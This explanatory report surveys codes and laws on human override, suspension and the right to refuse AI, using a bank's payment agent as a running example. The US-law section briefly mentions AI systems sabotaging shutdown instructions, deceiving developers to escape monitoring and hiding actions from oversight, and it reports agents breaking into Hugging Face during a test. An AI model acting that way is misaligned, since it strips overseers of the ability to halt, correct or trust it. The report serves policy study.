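# Human override and the right to suspend AI systems

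## What the ethics codes promise

Human override is people's power to reverse, correct or halt what an AI system does. Since 2019, governments, expert groups and international organisations have written it into codes of AI ethics, often alongside a promise that people may decline to deal with an AI system at all. Most of these codes are voluntary and brief, with only a sentence or two on override, so an organisation that wants to follow one must work out which controls to build and who should hold them.

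China's Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence, dated 25 September 2021, makes the broadest promise. Under Article 3(4), people have full power to decide for themselves. They may choose whether to accept an AI service, and they may withdraw from an interaction with AI or suspend an AI system at any time. The article also sets a general aim that AI should always remain under human control.

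A specialist committee on AI governance, set up under China's Ministry of Science and Technology in February 2019, issued the Norms. In Shen's *Chinese AI gets ethical guidelines for the first time*, Rebecca Arcesati of the German think tank Merics described them as the government's first specification on AI ethics, after documents that held only high-level principles. CSET's *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021), a translation from Georgetown University, notes that the Norms specify no means of enforcement and no punishment. Article 25 puts them into force from the day of publication, so the label "not yet enacted" in AGORA's *Ethical Norms for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2021), an entry in a database of AI policy documents, is misleading.

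The English versions disagree at two points that matter to anyone who builds from them. One is that AGORA's text puts AI "under meaningful human control", while CSET's says "under human control". The Chinese original, in the Ministry of Science and Technology's *《新一代人工智能伦理规范》发布* (2021), reads 始终处于人类控制之下, "always under human control", and has no word for "meaningful". The addition matters because "meaningful human control" comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, where it implies that the person in control has the information and the time to make a real decision. The Norms contain no such test.

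The translations also disagree on the verb. People may "terminate" a system in CSET's version, "discontinue" it in Shen's and "suspend" it in AGORA's. The original uses 中止, and "suspend" is the better translation because Chinese legal drafters normally use 中止 for a halt that someone can later lift and 终止 for a final end. Suspending a system also requires different engineering from terminating it.

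### The terms, at a bank

Suppose a bank runs an AI agent in its customer-service chat. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps and acts through software tools, accounts or machines. This one can answer questions, move money and schedule payments. The company that developed the agent is the provider, the bank is the operator (EU law calls it the deployer), and the customer is the user. The customer's landlord is an affected person, because the agent acts on the rent payment due to him although he has never used it.

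| Term | Meaning | At the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Declining an AI service before it starts, or asking for a human or non-AI alternative | The customer asks for a clerk before the chat begins |
| Exit | A user's ending of an interaction that is under way | The customer leaves halfway through |
| Override | A human's replacement or reversal of a particular output or action, while the system keeps running | A clerk cancels one transfer and the agent goes on serving customers |
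| Intervention | Any human act that changes what a running system does, including override | The clerk cancels the transfer, corrects the payee's details or takes over the conversation |
| Suspension | A halt that leaves the system able to resume | The bank halts the agent for everyone and holds its unfinished tasks |
| Shutdown | An end to operation, after which the system must start afresh | The bank closes the agent down, along with its open conversations and unfinished tasks |

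A customer who leaves the chat may end only the conversation. If the agent has already scheduled the rent for Friday, the payment will still go out unless the bank has set up the chat so that leaving it cancels pending payments, which the customer may not want. Suspending the agent stops the questionable transfer, but it also stops the agent for every other customer, including some with payments due that day.

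Two more terms describe how well a halt works. A halted system is in a safe state if it causes no further harm and can be left until someone attends to it. The bank's agent is not in a safe state if it stops after taking money from one account but before crediting another. Stopping time runs from the first sign of trouble to the system's last action. Suppose an odd transfer goes out at 10:00, an alert reaches a supervisor at 10:06, the manager with authority to halt the agent decides to do so at 10:15, and the last queued transfer leaves at 10:20. The stopping time is twenty minutes, even if the halt command took only a second.

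Article 3(4) of the Chinese code grants all its rights to 人类, human beings in general. Later articles are more specific about two of these rights. Article 16 requires suppliers to give users a simple, understandable way to choose or leave the AI mode, and Article 19 directs people who use AI to respect others' right not to. No later article is as specific about the right to suspend a system. The closest is Article 17, which requires suppliers to be ready to help "relevant" parties intervene in a system in accordance with laws and regulations.

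So a bank customer can cite one article on refusal and another on exit, but none that lets her halt the bank's agent herself. The sensible reading is probably that each user may leave and that some authorised person must always be able to suspend the system. The committee did not write this down, and Article 24 leaves more detailed rules to ministries, companies and universities.

### Four other codes

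Russia's *AI Ethics Code* of 2021 makes a narrower promise about letting users end an interaction with AI. Clause 2.5 encourages "AI Actors", who include developers, operators and even customers, to tell users when they are dealing with AI in matters that affect human rights and critical areas of life. It also encourages them to ensure that "such interaction can be terminated at the request of the user". The word "such" limits the promise to those matters, so it would probably cover a dispute over a frozen account but not a question about opening hours. Clause 3.1 calls for comprehensive human supervision of any AI system, to an extent that depends on the system's purpose, and for a chance to cancel or prevent "socially and legally significant decisions" where reasonably applicable. This lets humans override decisions but gives them no right to suspend the system. Organisations join the Code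 voluntarily, though membership may count in their favour when they seek support measures.

In the European Union, a High-Level Expert Group that the European Commission had appointed published its Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI in 2019. The group was mostly concerned with human oversight, meaning supervision of a running system by people assigned to notice problems and intervene. It described three arrangements:

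- Human-in-the-loop: a person can intervene in every decision cycle of the system. The group thought this neither possible nor desirable in many cases.
- Human-on-the-loop: people can intervene during the design cycle, and they monitor the system in operation.
- Human-in-command: people oversee the system's activity as a whole and decide when and how to use it, which includes deciding not to use it or keeping the ability to override its decisions.

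The group's checklist for developers also includes questions about whether there is a stop button or a procedure for safely aborting an operation, and whether that procedure aborts the whole process, aborts part of it, or hands control to a person. The guidelines offer members of the public less, namely the option of a human instead of an AI system where fundamental rights require it.

The Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, which UNESCO (2021) adopted at its General Conference in Paris, is addressed to states. It accepts that people may cede control to AI systems in limited contexts, as long as the decision to cede it remains with people, and it advises against ceding decisions over life and death. Its chapter on health and social well-being says states should ensure that users can recognise an AI system that imitates a living being, refuse to interact with it and ask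 for human intervention. The framework also gives societies "a basis to accept or reject AI technologies", according to UN India's summary, *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

The Council of the OECD, a group of mostly rich market economies, revised Principle 1.4(b) to its present form on 3 May 2024. *Robustness, security and safety (Principle 1.4)* states that mechanisms should exist, "as appropriate", so that AI systems that risk undue harm or behave in undesired ways "can be overridden, repaired, and/or decommissioned safely as needed". The clause covers override, repair and decommissioning (the permanent retirement of a system), but does not mention suspension. It is also weaker than the OECD's announcement of the change, which said that "robust mechanisms and safeguards" would be in place and left out "as appropriate".

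| Code | Who may act | Who must make it possible | Over what | When |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese Norms | Human beings; users, for refusal and exit | Suppliers, for refusal and exit; nobody named for suspension | A service, an interaction, a system's operation | At any time, for exit and suspension |
| Russian *AI Ethics Code* | The user, for exit; "a person", for override | AI Actors that have joined | Interactions and decisions of some weight | On the user's request; for override, at any stage where reasonable |
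| EU expert group | Human overseers; the public, for refusal | Developers and operators | Single decisions, or the use of the system | According to the arrangement chosen |
| UNESCO | Users, for refusal; people in general, for control | Member states | AI that imitates a living being; the ceding of control | No time stated |
| OECD | Nobody named | Nobody named | The system | When it risks undue harm or misbehaves |

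Only the Chinese Norms contain an unconditional right to suspend a running system, but they do not identify who holds that right or who must honour it. The Russian exit clause has weaker wording but is easier to act on because it specifies what the user can request and which organisation should comply, so a bank, for example, could quickly add a button for making the request.

### What China added in 2026

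Ten Chinese government departments jointly issued trial measures on the ethics review of AI research and development, which the industry ministry announced on 3 April 2026, according to Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026). The document is dated 20 March, according to the reprint in *清风物语* (2026), an internal bulletin of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Universities, companies and other bodies whose AI work raises ethical risks must submit it to an ethics committee or an outside review centre.

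Article 15(3) requires reviewers to consider whether a model or system leaves its users able to "control, guide, and intervene in" its basic operation, as translated in Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* (2026). The Chinese can also be read more weakly, as requiring only that users have the basic operations for controlling and intervening. The article also leaves unclear whether the "user" of a bank's agent is the customer or the bank's own staff. A committee could therefore pass the agent because clerks can cancel transfers, without asking what the customer can do.

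Article 17 of the measures does give the committee a power to suspend, but only over the research or development activity. Follow-up reviews take place at least every twelve months, or every six for projects on a special list that includes highly autonomous decision systems in settings with safety or health risks. This process can halt a project, but it is far too slow to stop a misbehaving agent. Unlike the Norms, the measures carry penalties, which Article 32 takes from existing statutes on cybersecurity, data and personal information. Geopolitechs also writes in its introduction that algorithm audits now require human override functions on ride-hailing and food-delivery platforms, but no article of the measures contains such a requirement.

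The second document is TC260-005, the *Ethics-Safety Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Applications 1.0*, which China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, released on 19 May 2026. Tsinghua University, Alibaba, Huawei and DeepSeek were among the drafters, according to *Guideline calls for human-centric AI* (Jiang and Shi, 2026). *SAC/TC260(Cybersecurity) Publishes Reference AI Ethics-Safety Guidelines* (2026), by SESEC, a European standards office in China, describes the guidelines as a reference document that creates no new rules.

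The guidelines are useful to a designer because they divide the work between app developers and service providers. According to TC260's own summary, in SESEC's *Translation of Official Interpretation of TC260-005 Ethics-Safety Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2026), developers should ensure transparency and control, and service providers should guarantee a right to opt out and set up emergency intervention mechanisms. The bank would itself be a service provider. The summary does not specify what a person may opt out of. The April draft was clearer, and called for service providers to give users clear mechanisms to refuse or stop AI use, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Information Security Standardisation Technical Committee closes consultation on Ethical Security Guidelines* (2026).

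TC260-005 also limits where human control is required. Jiang and Shi quote it as calling for human control, emergency response and intervention "at key stages", and for people to retain "judgment, supervision, intervention and correction" in key processes. On 30 November 2026, a national ethics subcommittee released guidelines on robot research with similar wording. Gu (2026) reported in *智能机器人研发迎伦理指引 确保人类拥有必要干预和最终控制能力* that, under these guidelines, humans should keep "necessary" intervention and final control over robots' decisions and actions. Chinese drafters have thus moved some way from the open promise of 2021 towards duties for named parties at specific stages.

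### Three readings of constant control

"Always under human control" can mean that someone can always stop the system, that someone is always watching it, or that someone approves each action it takes. The number of staff the bank needs depends on which meaning applies. For illustration, its agent might hold 20,000 six-minute conversations over a ten-hour day, send ten messages in each, and make 3,000 transfers a day.

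**A standing ability to stop** requires very few people. The bank needs a halt control that works even when the agent malfunctions, a person with authority to use it who is reachable whenever the agent runs, and a safe state for the agent to stop in. Nobody has to watch the agent while it works properly. But the control only helps if someone notices the problem in time. If the first sign of trouble is a customer's complaint on Monday about a transfer on Saturday, nobody will have known to use the control over the weekend.

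**Continuous watching** closes that gap but requires more staff or software. At the assumed volume, 200 conversations are in progress at any moment. If one employee can follow ten, the bank needs twenty people on duty all day. Software could instead pick out conversations for review, but the staff would then be watching the software's selections rather than every conversation. Staff also need screens that show what the agent is about to do and a way to act on what they see, since a supervisor who has to file a ticket about a bad transfer can do little more than watch.

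**Approval of every act** limits the agent to proposing actions. If a clerk takes a minute to review each of the 3,000 transfers, approval takes 50 hours of work a day, or about seven full-time staff. If "every act" includes each of the 200,000 messages, at twenty seconds apiece, it takes over 1,100 hours and some 150 staff, and the bank would gain little by having the agent write the replies. The bank must also decide what happens to a proposal that no one answers, because if it goes through automatically after an hour, the agent can act without approval.

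The Chinese wording best fits a standing ability to intervene. The committee attached 随时, "at any time", to the rights to withdraw and to suspend, which does not oblige people to use those rights constantly. The OECD clause similarly requires only that a system can be overridden when something goes wrong. Russia's "comprehensive" supervision sounds closer to continuous watching, but the clause lets its extent vary with the system's purpose. The EU expert group most clearly rejects intervention in every decision as a general rule. None of these texts supports the claim that every act needs prior approval, although TC260-005's reference to key processes leaves room to require it for some.

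A system built to satisfy one reading of human override may not satisfy another. Suppose a bank uses an AI agent to make transfers and has clerks approve every transfer above a set amount. A fraudster persuades the agent to split a large sum into forty small transfers, and none of them reaches a clerk. Someone monitoring the agent might spot the pattern, but would need a halt control that reaches the payment system to stop the transfers still in the queue. The bank therefore needs approval for large or irreversible transfers, alerts and a human monitor for the rest, and a halt control that is always available for both.

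## Which promises have become legal duties

None of the codes described so far legally requires the bank to build these controls. Only a statute, a regulation or an official order made under one can create a legal duty. By late 2026, few of these required anyone to be able to halt an AI system, and some of those that did had not yet taken effect.

Anyone who wants to know whether a particular system must be stoppable can work through five questions for each country where it runs:

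1. Does the law cover this kind of system? Legislators usually tie the duty to a use, such as credit scoring, or to the size of the developer.
2. Does the text bind, and has it taken effect? A bill or a technical standard binds nobody by itself, and a statute's duties may start years after its adoption.
3. Who owes the duty? It may fall on the provider, on the operator, or on whoever receives an official's order.
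4. What has to stop? An order that ends sales can leave every installed copy running.
5. Does a law that is not about AI apply? Rules on vehicles or exports can also force a halt.

### Seven binding requirements in forty instruments

In *The Law of Stop* (2026), Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, examined forty AI governance instruments for provisions on halting. The instruments included statutes, international codes, technical standards and company policies. The second version of the paper, dated 4 October 2026, counts a provision if it empowers someone to order the interruption of a system or service, or requires someone to interrupt it or make interruption possible. It also counts an order to end a legal violation if complying may require the company to stop providing its system.

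Seven instruments contain a binding requirement of this kind: the EU AI Act, California's AI Transparency Act, two sets of Chinese measures (on generative AI and on human-like services), two Korean framework acts and Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence. Only the requirements in the EU Act, the older Korean act and the Vietnamese law apply to a system in operation. Under California's Act, if a business customer modifies a licensed system so that it can no longer label its output as AI-generated, the provider must revoke the customer's licence within 96 hours of finding out. The customer must then stop using the system, but it keeps running for everyone else.

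The figure of seven in forty understates how much the law requires. Thirteen of the forty are American state statutes on companion chatbots, all addressing the same problem, and another twelve are standards, company policies or voluntary pledges, which are not legally binding. Seven of the remaining fifteen contain a requirement. However, Perez counted generously. Korea's newer act, which is specifically about AI, is included because it lets a minister order a company to "cease or correct" a violation, although it does not require systems to have a shutdown function.

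The counting rule also excludes provisions that end the service for only one user, such as Article 19 of China's 2026 measures, which requires a provider to stop when a user asks to leave. A law could therefore protect a user's ability to leave very well and still not be among the seven. The survey also excludes rights over individual automated decisions, such as those in Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation.

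Laws about older activities can also apply when those activities involve AI, so a bank that finds no relevant duty in AI law still has to check the rules on banking and payments. A Texas statute requires the responsible department to suspend, revoke, cancel or restrict the authorisation of an automated vehicle that is not in safe operating condition. Even a general export power can halt an AI system. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, an AI developer, to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

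### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act's rules on human oversight apply to "high-risk" systems, which fall into two groups. Annex III lists sensitive uses such as hiring, education, the administration of justice and assessing creditworthiness. Annex I covers AI in products already subject to EU safety law, such as machinery and medical devices. The bank's agent as described so far is probably in neither group, because answering questions and moving money are not listed uses. It would become high-risk if it also scored customers' creditworthiness to decide on overdrafts.

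Putting a clerk between the score and the customer would not necessarily change that. According to *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026), the European Commission's draft guidelines still class a system as high-risk if the person in between cannot in fact overturn its output. Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, likewise reads Article 14 as requiring that the overseer be able to override the system, not just be present.

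Article 14(4) lists what the people assigned to oversight must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". Two items on the list concern control over the running system:

- Point (d) covers override. Overseers must be able to decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or to disregard, override or reverse its output.
- Point (e) covers intervention and halting. Overseers must be able to intervene in the system's operation, or interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state".

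A clerk who can reject a credit score but cannot halt the agent has the first ability without the second.

The provider must build these abilities into the system before the bank receives it, assess them in the technical documentation and explain them in the instructions for use. The bank, as operator, must assign the oversight to competent, trained staff with enough authority. It must also monitor the system. If the bank has reason to think the system may present a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend use under Article 26(5) and then tell the provider or distributor and the national authority without undue delay.

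This duty to suspend covers only the bank's own use. If the same agent serves thirty other banks, it keeps serving each of them until that bank suspends it or the provider disables or withdraws it under Article 20. The bank also decides for itself whether it has reason to suspend, and it monitors the agent using the provider's instructions. Perez calls this a self-judging trigger and points out that the Act gives operators no independent way to find the risks.

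No public authority has power over the stop button. If a national market surveillance authority finds that a system presents a risk, it must first require the responsible company to correct, withdraw or recall the system within 15 working days at most. The authority takes its own measures only if the company fails to act. The Act's definition of a recall includes disabling a system's use, so an authority can eventually end a system's operation, but the process takes days. The Commission can likewise require a provider to withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, a large model on which other companies build their systems. It can fine a provider that fails to comply up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

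The stop-button duty does not yet apply. Bauer reports that an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the Annex III duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The duties for products under Annex I now start on 2 August 2028. Article 111 also exempts most high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. A bank that buys a credit-scoring agent in 2026 may therefore never have a right to a stop button under the Act, and should ask for one in the contract.

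The technical detail should eventually come from a harmonised standard, which European bodies write at the Commission's request. The standards organisations CEN and CENELEC have been drafting one, prEN 18229-1, on logging, transparency and human oversight. If the Commission publishes a reference to such a standard in the EU's Official Journal, the law presumes that a provider who follows it complies with the matching articles. Until then, following the draft gives a provider no legal protection.

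### Korea, Vietnam and China

Korea and Vietnam give officials a power that the EU Act withholds, while China's 2026 measures combine a company's duty with a regulator's sanction.

| Provision | Who decides | Trigger | Who carries out the halt | What stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 26(5) | The operator | Reason to consider that the system presents a risk | The operator | The operator's own use |
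| Korea, Article 60(3) | The head of any central government agency | Imminent harm to life or body | The developer, service provider or user who receives the request | The running system or its service |
| Vietnam, Article 12 | The developer or provider, or a state agency | A serious incident | The developer or provider | The system |
| China, Article 24 | The service provider | A major security threat in the service | The service provider | Some functions or the whole service |
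| China, Article 30 | The regulators | A violation that is serious or that the company refuses to correct | The service provider | The service |

Under a 2020 provision of Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization, an agency head can request an "emergency shutdown" before anyone has come to harm, and the recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to. But under the Act, the science minister can only recommend, not require, that companies build a shutdown function. A company could therefore receive a request it cannot carry out, and the Act does not settle whether that would be good cause.

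Perez doubts that the Korean power would work in a real emergency, because it is spread across the whole central government and no institution is dedicated to it. The power would also help the bank's customers little, since a large number of wrong transfers does not normally threaten anyone's life or body. Korea's newer Framework Act on AI, in force since January 2026, adds no power to halt a running system, though it provides for research into how to implement the older act's emergency shutdown.

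Vietnam's law has been in force since 1 March 2026 and, in Perez's view, divides responsibilities most completely. After a serious incident, developers and providers must fix, temporarily suspend or recall the system and notify the authorities. Operators and users must record and report the incident and help fix it. State agencies can require a suspension when necessary. A Vietnamese bank that noticed a serious fault would have to report it but, unlike a bank under the EU Act, would have no express duty to suspend its use of the system.

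A transitional rule in Article 35 goes further for systems already running when the law took effect. They have twelve months to comply, or eighteen in healthcare, education and finance. During that time, the state authority can have a system suspended or terminated if it determines that the system poses a risk of serious harm, even if no incident has occurred.

China's measures on human-like interactive services took effect on 15 July 2026. They cover AI that imitates people, such as companion apps, so they would probably not apply to a plain payments agent. Under Article 24, a service provider that discovers a major security threat must limit functions or stop the service, and must store the relevant records. Perez found no other instrument in force with any rule on what to preserve when a system stops.

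Article 30 lets regulators warn a company, order corrections and suspend the registration of new accounts. They order it to stop the service only if it refuses to correct the problem or the circumstances are serious. Fines run from 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, or up to 200,000 yuan if a violation harms people's life or health. These are small sums for a large technology company. These measures turn the power to suspend, which the 2021 Norms promised to human beings in general, into a duty of companies and a sanction for regulators.

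### American bills and orders

California's SB 1047 was the first American proposal to require an off switch by law. It would have required developers of the largest models to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown", covering training, the model and all derivatives under the developer's control. Developers would have had to state in advance when they would carry out a shutdown and consider whether it might disrupt critical infrastructure. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. California and New York have since passed laws that require developers to report critical safety incidents, including cases where a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring, but neither law gives anyone the authority to halt the model.

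The main federal proposal is the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917), which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced on 23 July 2026. It would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the technical capability to "throttle, suspend, or shut them down", according to Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH FOR AI* (2026). Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported that the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November. Lieu wanted it passed before the current Congress ended; otherwise he would have to reintroduce it.

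The proposed US AI Kill Switch Act would cover systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to train and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year. The Department of Homeland Security could order the company to slow or halt its system after a "covered incident". According to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, such incidents include a system sabotaging an instruction to shut down, hiding its actions from monitoring, or causing at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage through unintended conduct. The order would have to be proportionate, so officials might first have the company restrict access or disable one capability. The company would carry out the order itself, preserve the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and operational records, and confirm that it had complied.

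A company could ask the department to reconsider within 48 hours, but would have to obey in the meantime. Defying an emergency order could cost it $20 million a day. As Perez notes, the bill sets no time limit on an order and no conditions for restarting.

The bill also might not have applied to a breach that OpenAI disclosed two days before the bill was introduced. OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during an internal test. The bill covers only incidents that occur outside structured testing, and only systems that a company offers to others. The breach began inside a test with an unreleased model, as Broadband Breakfast points out.

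The bank would not be a covered company under H.R. 9917, but the company whose model runs its agent might be. An emergency order to that company could then stop the agent without any decision by the bank. The bill partly accounts for this, since it might require developers to move dependent services to a backup system or an earlier version.

Another House bill, the Frontier Act, would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Because that power covers development, it might not apply to a model already in use.

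In the Senate, John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would require a kill switch in any advanced model sold in the United States and let the developer decide whether to use it. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, reported on 15 September that none of the Senate's AI bills had a timetable for a vote. The next day, Kennedy tried to pass his bill by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block, and Rand Paul objected. Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions, as Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reported. He has a point about scope, because a duty that covers every advanced model would include systems that could cause harm if they stopped suddenly. The House bill partly addresses this with thresholds and graduated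 measures.

California Governor Newsom signed an executive order on frontier AI on 18 September 2026. The order asks for recommendations on emergency shutdown mechanisms, with continuing independent verification that they work, and five days later the governor's office named four expert advisers, Financial Express reported. This request puts no duty on developers, so an enforceable requirement would need further action by the state.

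### Standards that recommend a halt

Two widely used documents recommend controls of this kind but have no legal force. One is ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI systems. Perez found the relevant passages in Annex B, which contains only guidance. They suggest that organisations consider a rollback plan, support for turning features off, instructions to users on how and when to override the system, and human authority to override its decisions. An organisation can therefore be certified under the standard even if nobody has shown that its systems can be halted.

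The AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses firmer wording. Its item MANAGE 2.4 describes mechanisms "in place and applied", with assigned responsibilities, to supersede, disengage or deactivate a system whose performance or outcomes are inconsistent with its intended use. A bank can make this wording enforceable by copying it into its contract with its provider.

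### Article 14(4)(e) as a specification for the bank

Suppose the provider now sells the bank's agent with a credit-scoring function that decides on overdrafts, which makes the agent high-risk. The provider must then deliver it with the controls in Article 14, assuming the Act's dates apply to it. But Article 25 can make the bank the provider if it puts its own name on the agent, or if it adds credit scoring to an agent that the developer sold only for payments. The original developer would still owe the bank cooperation and reasonable technical access to help it show compliance, but the Act does not mention halting as part of this duty.

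The specification below takes the wording of the clause piece by piece, with two related duties at the end.

| Wording or duty | Specification for the agent | What the law leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| People assigned to human oversight | A trained supervisor with access to the halt control is on duty whenever the agent runs | **Open:** how many supervisors, and how quickly they must be reachable |
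| "Intervene in the operation" | A supervisor can cancel a pending transfer or take over a conversation while the agent keeps running | **Open:** whether the provider must supply this as well as a full halt, since the clause joins the two with "or" |
| "Interrupt the system" | One command stops new replies, credit decisions and transfers for all customers | **Open:** whether "the system" includes transfers already in the bank's payment queue |
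| "'Stop' button or a similar procedure" | The control is on the supervisor's screen, with a second route that works if the agent's software hangs | **Open:** the longest permissible stopping time, and whether the control must be independent of the agent |
| "Come to a halt" | The screen shows the agent's last action and confirms that no more have followed | **Open:** whether anyone must check that the agent has stopped |
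| "In a safe state" | No transfer remains half finished, queued transfers wait, and the bank keeps the records | **Open:** what a safe state is, in what order to stop things, and what to preserve |
| Instructions for use, Article 13(3)(d) | The provider explains the oversight measures, including how to halt the agent | **Settled** that the provider must explain them; **open:** how much detail |
| Suspension of use, Article 26(5) | The bank halts the agent when it has reason to consider that it presents a risk | **Settled** that the bank must suspend; **open:** what evidence is enough, and who may restart the agent |

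A recital in the Act's preamble calls for built-in constraints that the system itself cannot override, but recitals do not create legal duties of their own.

The open items can determine whether the stop button is useful. In the earlier example, the manager ordered a halt at 10:15 and the last queued transfer left at 10:20. A provider could argue that the five-minute delay complied with Article 14, because the agent stopped and the clause sets no time limit. The bank could require in the contract that the agent start no new transfers more than ten seconds after the command. It would also have to make its own payment system hold any transfers already queued, because the provider may be unable to do so.

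The contract should also settle whether the vendor or the customer's chief information officer may shut down AI that is part of business software, a question raised in IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*. Article 14 gives the bank's assigned staff the ability to do so. But if the model runs on the provider's servers, the provider can also halt it, so the bank needs to agree when the provider may do so, how much warning it will give, and what happens to payments due that day.

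## Letting people refuse AI

The stop button in the EU AI Act belongs to the bank's staff. A customer who would rather not deal with the agent at all depends on other laws and on how the bank sets up its chat. The bank can offer refusal and still make it useless in practice, so it has to get four steps right:

1. Tell people that AI is in use. Before the first message, the bank explains that an AI agent will reply and that it can move money. Since August 2026, Article 50 of the EU AI Act has required providers to design chat systems so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious.
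2. Offer the choice before the AI acts. If the customer sees the notice only after the agent has scored her for an overdraft, she has learned something but can no longer refuse.
3. Provide an alternative of comparable quality. If the agent can pay the rent today and the clerk can only take a message, most customers will use the agent whatever they prefer. No clerk can reply within a second at three in the morning, so a fair test is whether the customer can get the same result by the time she needs it.
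4. Attach no penalty. A fee for speaking to a clerk is an obvious one. Losing a discount, having to give a reason or facing the same question at every visit can also wear people down.

### Opt-in, opt-out and refusal on request

The bank must also decide what happens to customers who express no preference. Under opt-in, the AI stays off until the customer turns it on, and under opt-out, it stays on until she turns it off. Under refusal on request, the AI handles every contact first, and she has to ask for the alternative each time.

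Requiring customers to opt in gives the best evidence that they wanted the service, and that evidence matters most when a mistake is hard to reverse. But people tend to leave settings as they find them, so some who would benefit never discover the service. For instance, a customer who struggles with the language her bank uses might have liked an agent that speaks her own.

An opt-out setting spares people that search, and one decision can last for years. But a customer who never notices the setting has not agreed to anything. The setting also has to cover every AI feature and stay in place after software updates.

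Letting people refuse AI on request is cheap to build and suits a telephone line, where the bank may not know who is calling. But callers have to ask every time, and people who are ill, hurried or unsure of themselves are the least likely to insist.

The bank could use different arrangements for different tasks. It could answer general questions with AI and transfer customers to a person on request, but require customers to opt in before the agent may move their money.

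### AI features that arrive switched on

Large software companies have often left AI features on unless users turn them off, or given users no way to refuse them. When Meta brought its AI assistant to WhatsApp in Europe in March 2025, it gave users no setting to remove the button, though they could ignore it. Google told users in 2025 that they could not turn off AI Overviews, the generated summaries above its search results. They could select a "Web" filter to see plain links, but had to do so for each search.

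Microsoft offered a plan without its AI assistant, Copilot, but made it hard to find, according to Australia's consumer regulator. In January 2025 the company added Copilot to personal and family subscriptions for its office software and raised the price. The regulator sued in October 2025, alleging that Microsoft had led about 2.7 million Australian subscribers to believe they must accept Copilot at the higher price or cancel. A "Classic" plan without Copilot was available at the old price, but subscribers saw it only once they had started to cancel. Microsoft apologised in November 2025 and offered refunds.

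Version 148 of Mozilla's Firefox browser, released in February 2026, has a single setting that blocks the browser's generative AI features, including ones Mozilla adds later, so a user has to refuse only once. The setting covers only the browser's own features, so a chat agent on a bank's website still loads.

### Article 22 of the GDPR

In the EU, people's main protection against fully automated decisions is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. An automated refusal of credit would normally qualify. Article 22 does not give people a general right to avoid chatbots, since being told a bank's opening hours, for example, has no such effect.

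AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, describes the rule as a general ban with exceptions. An organisation may automate such a decision if this is necessary to enter into or perform a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

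The customer's right to reach a human starts at a different point depending on which exception the bank uses. If the bank relies on consent, she can refuse before the agent decides, and her consent is not valid if refusing would have put her at a disadvantage. If the bank relies on the contract exception, the agent can decide first, and a clerk only has to look at the case after she asks.

The ban would be easy to avoid if any human involvement exempted a decision. European data protection authorities therefore advised in 2018 that the human must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and that their involvement must be more than a token gesture. Two sets of court rulings in 2023 showed how this works in practice.

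One case concerned SCHUFA, a German company that calculates scores predicting whether people will repay their debts. After a lender refused a woman credit, she asked SCHUFA for information about her score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the number and that the lender made the decision. On 7 December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the rule would apply only to the lender, which could not explain the score. Under this judgment, the bank's provider could legally be the one making the decision, even if a clerk at the bank sends the letter.

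The other rulings came from the Amsterdam Court of Appeal on 4 April 2023, in cases drivers had brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Uber had deactivated drivers' accounts over suspected fraud and said that members of its risk team had reviewed the cases. The court was not persuaded that their review was much more than symbolic, and treated the deactivations as solely automated. It also applied Article 22 to some of the systems that set drivers' pay or allocated their work, and to Ola's fraud scores.

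Suppose a clerk at the bank confirms 300 overdraft refusals a day and has never changed one. Under the Amsterdam court's reasoning, the bank would struggle to show that a human had made these decisions. It would need to show what the clerk looked at and that she could have decided otherwise.

### Changes to Article 22 since 2025

The United Kingdom kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed the general ban on significant automated decisions from February 2026. Organisations may now make most of these decisions if they tell the person, let her respond and contest the decision, and provide human intervention on request. Stricter rules remain for sensitive data, such as health records. A British customer can therefore still seek a remedy after a decision but has lost much of the protection that applied before it was made.

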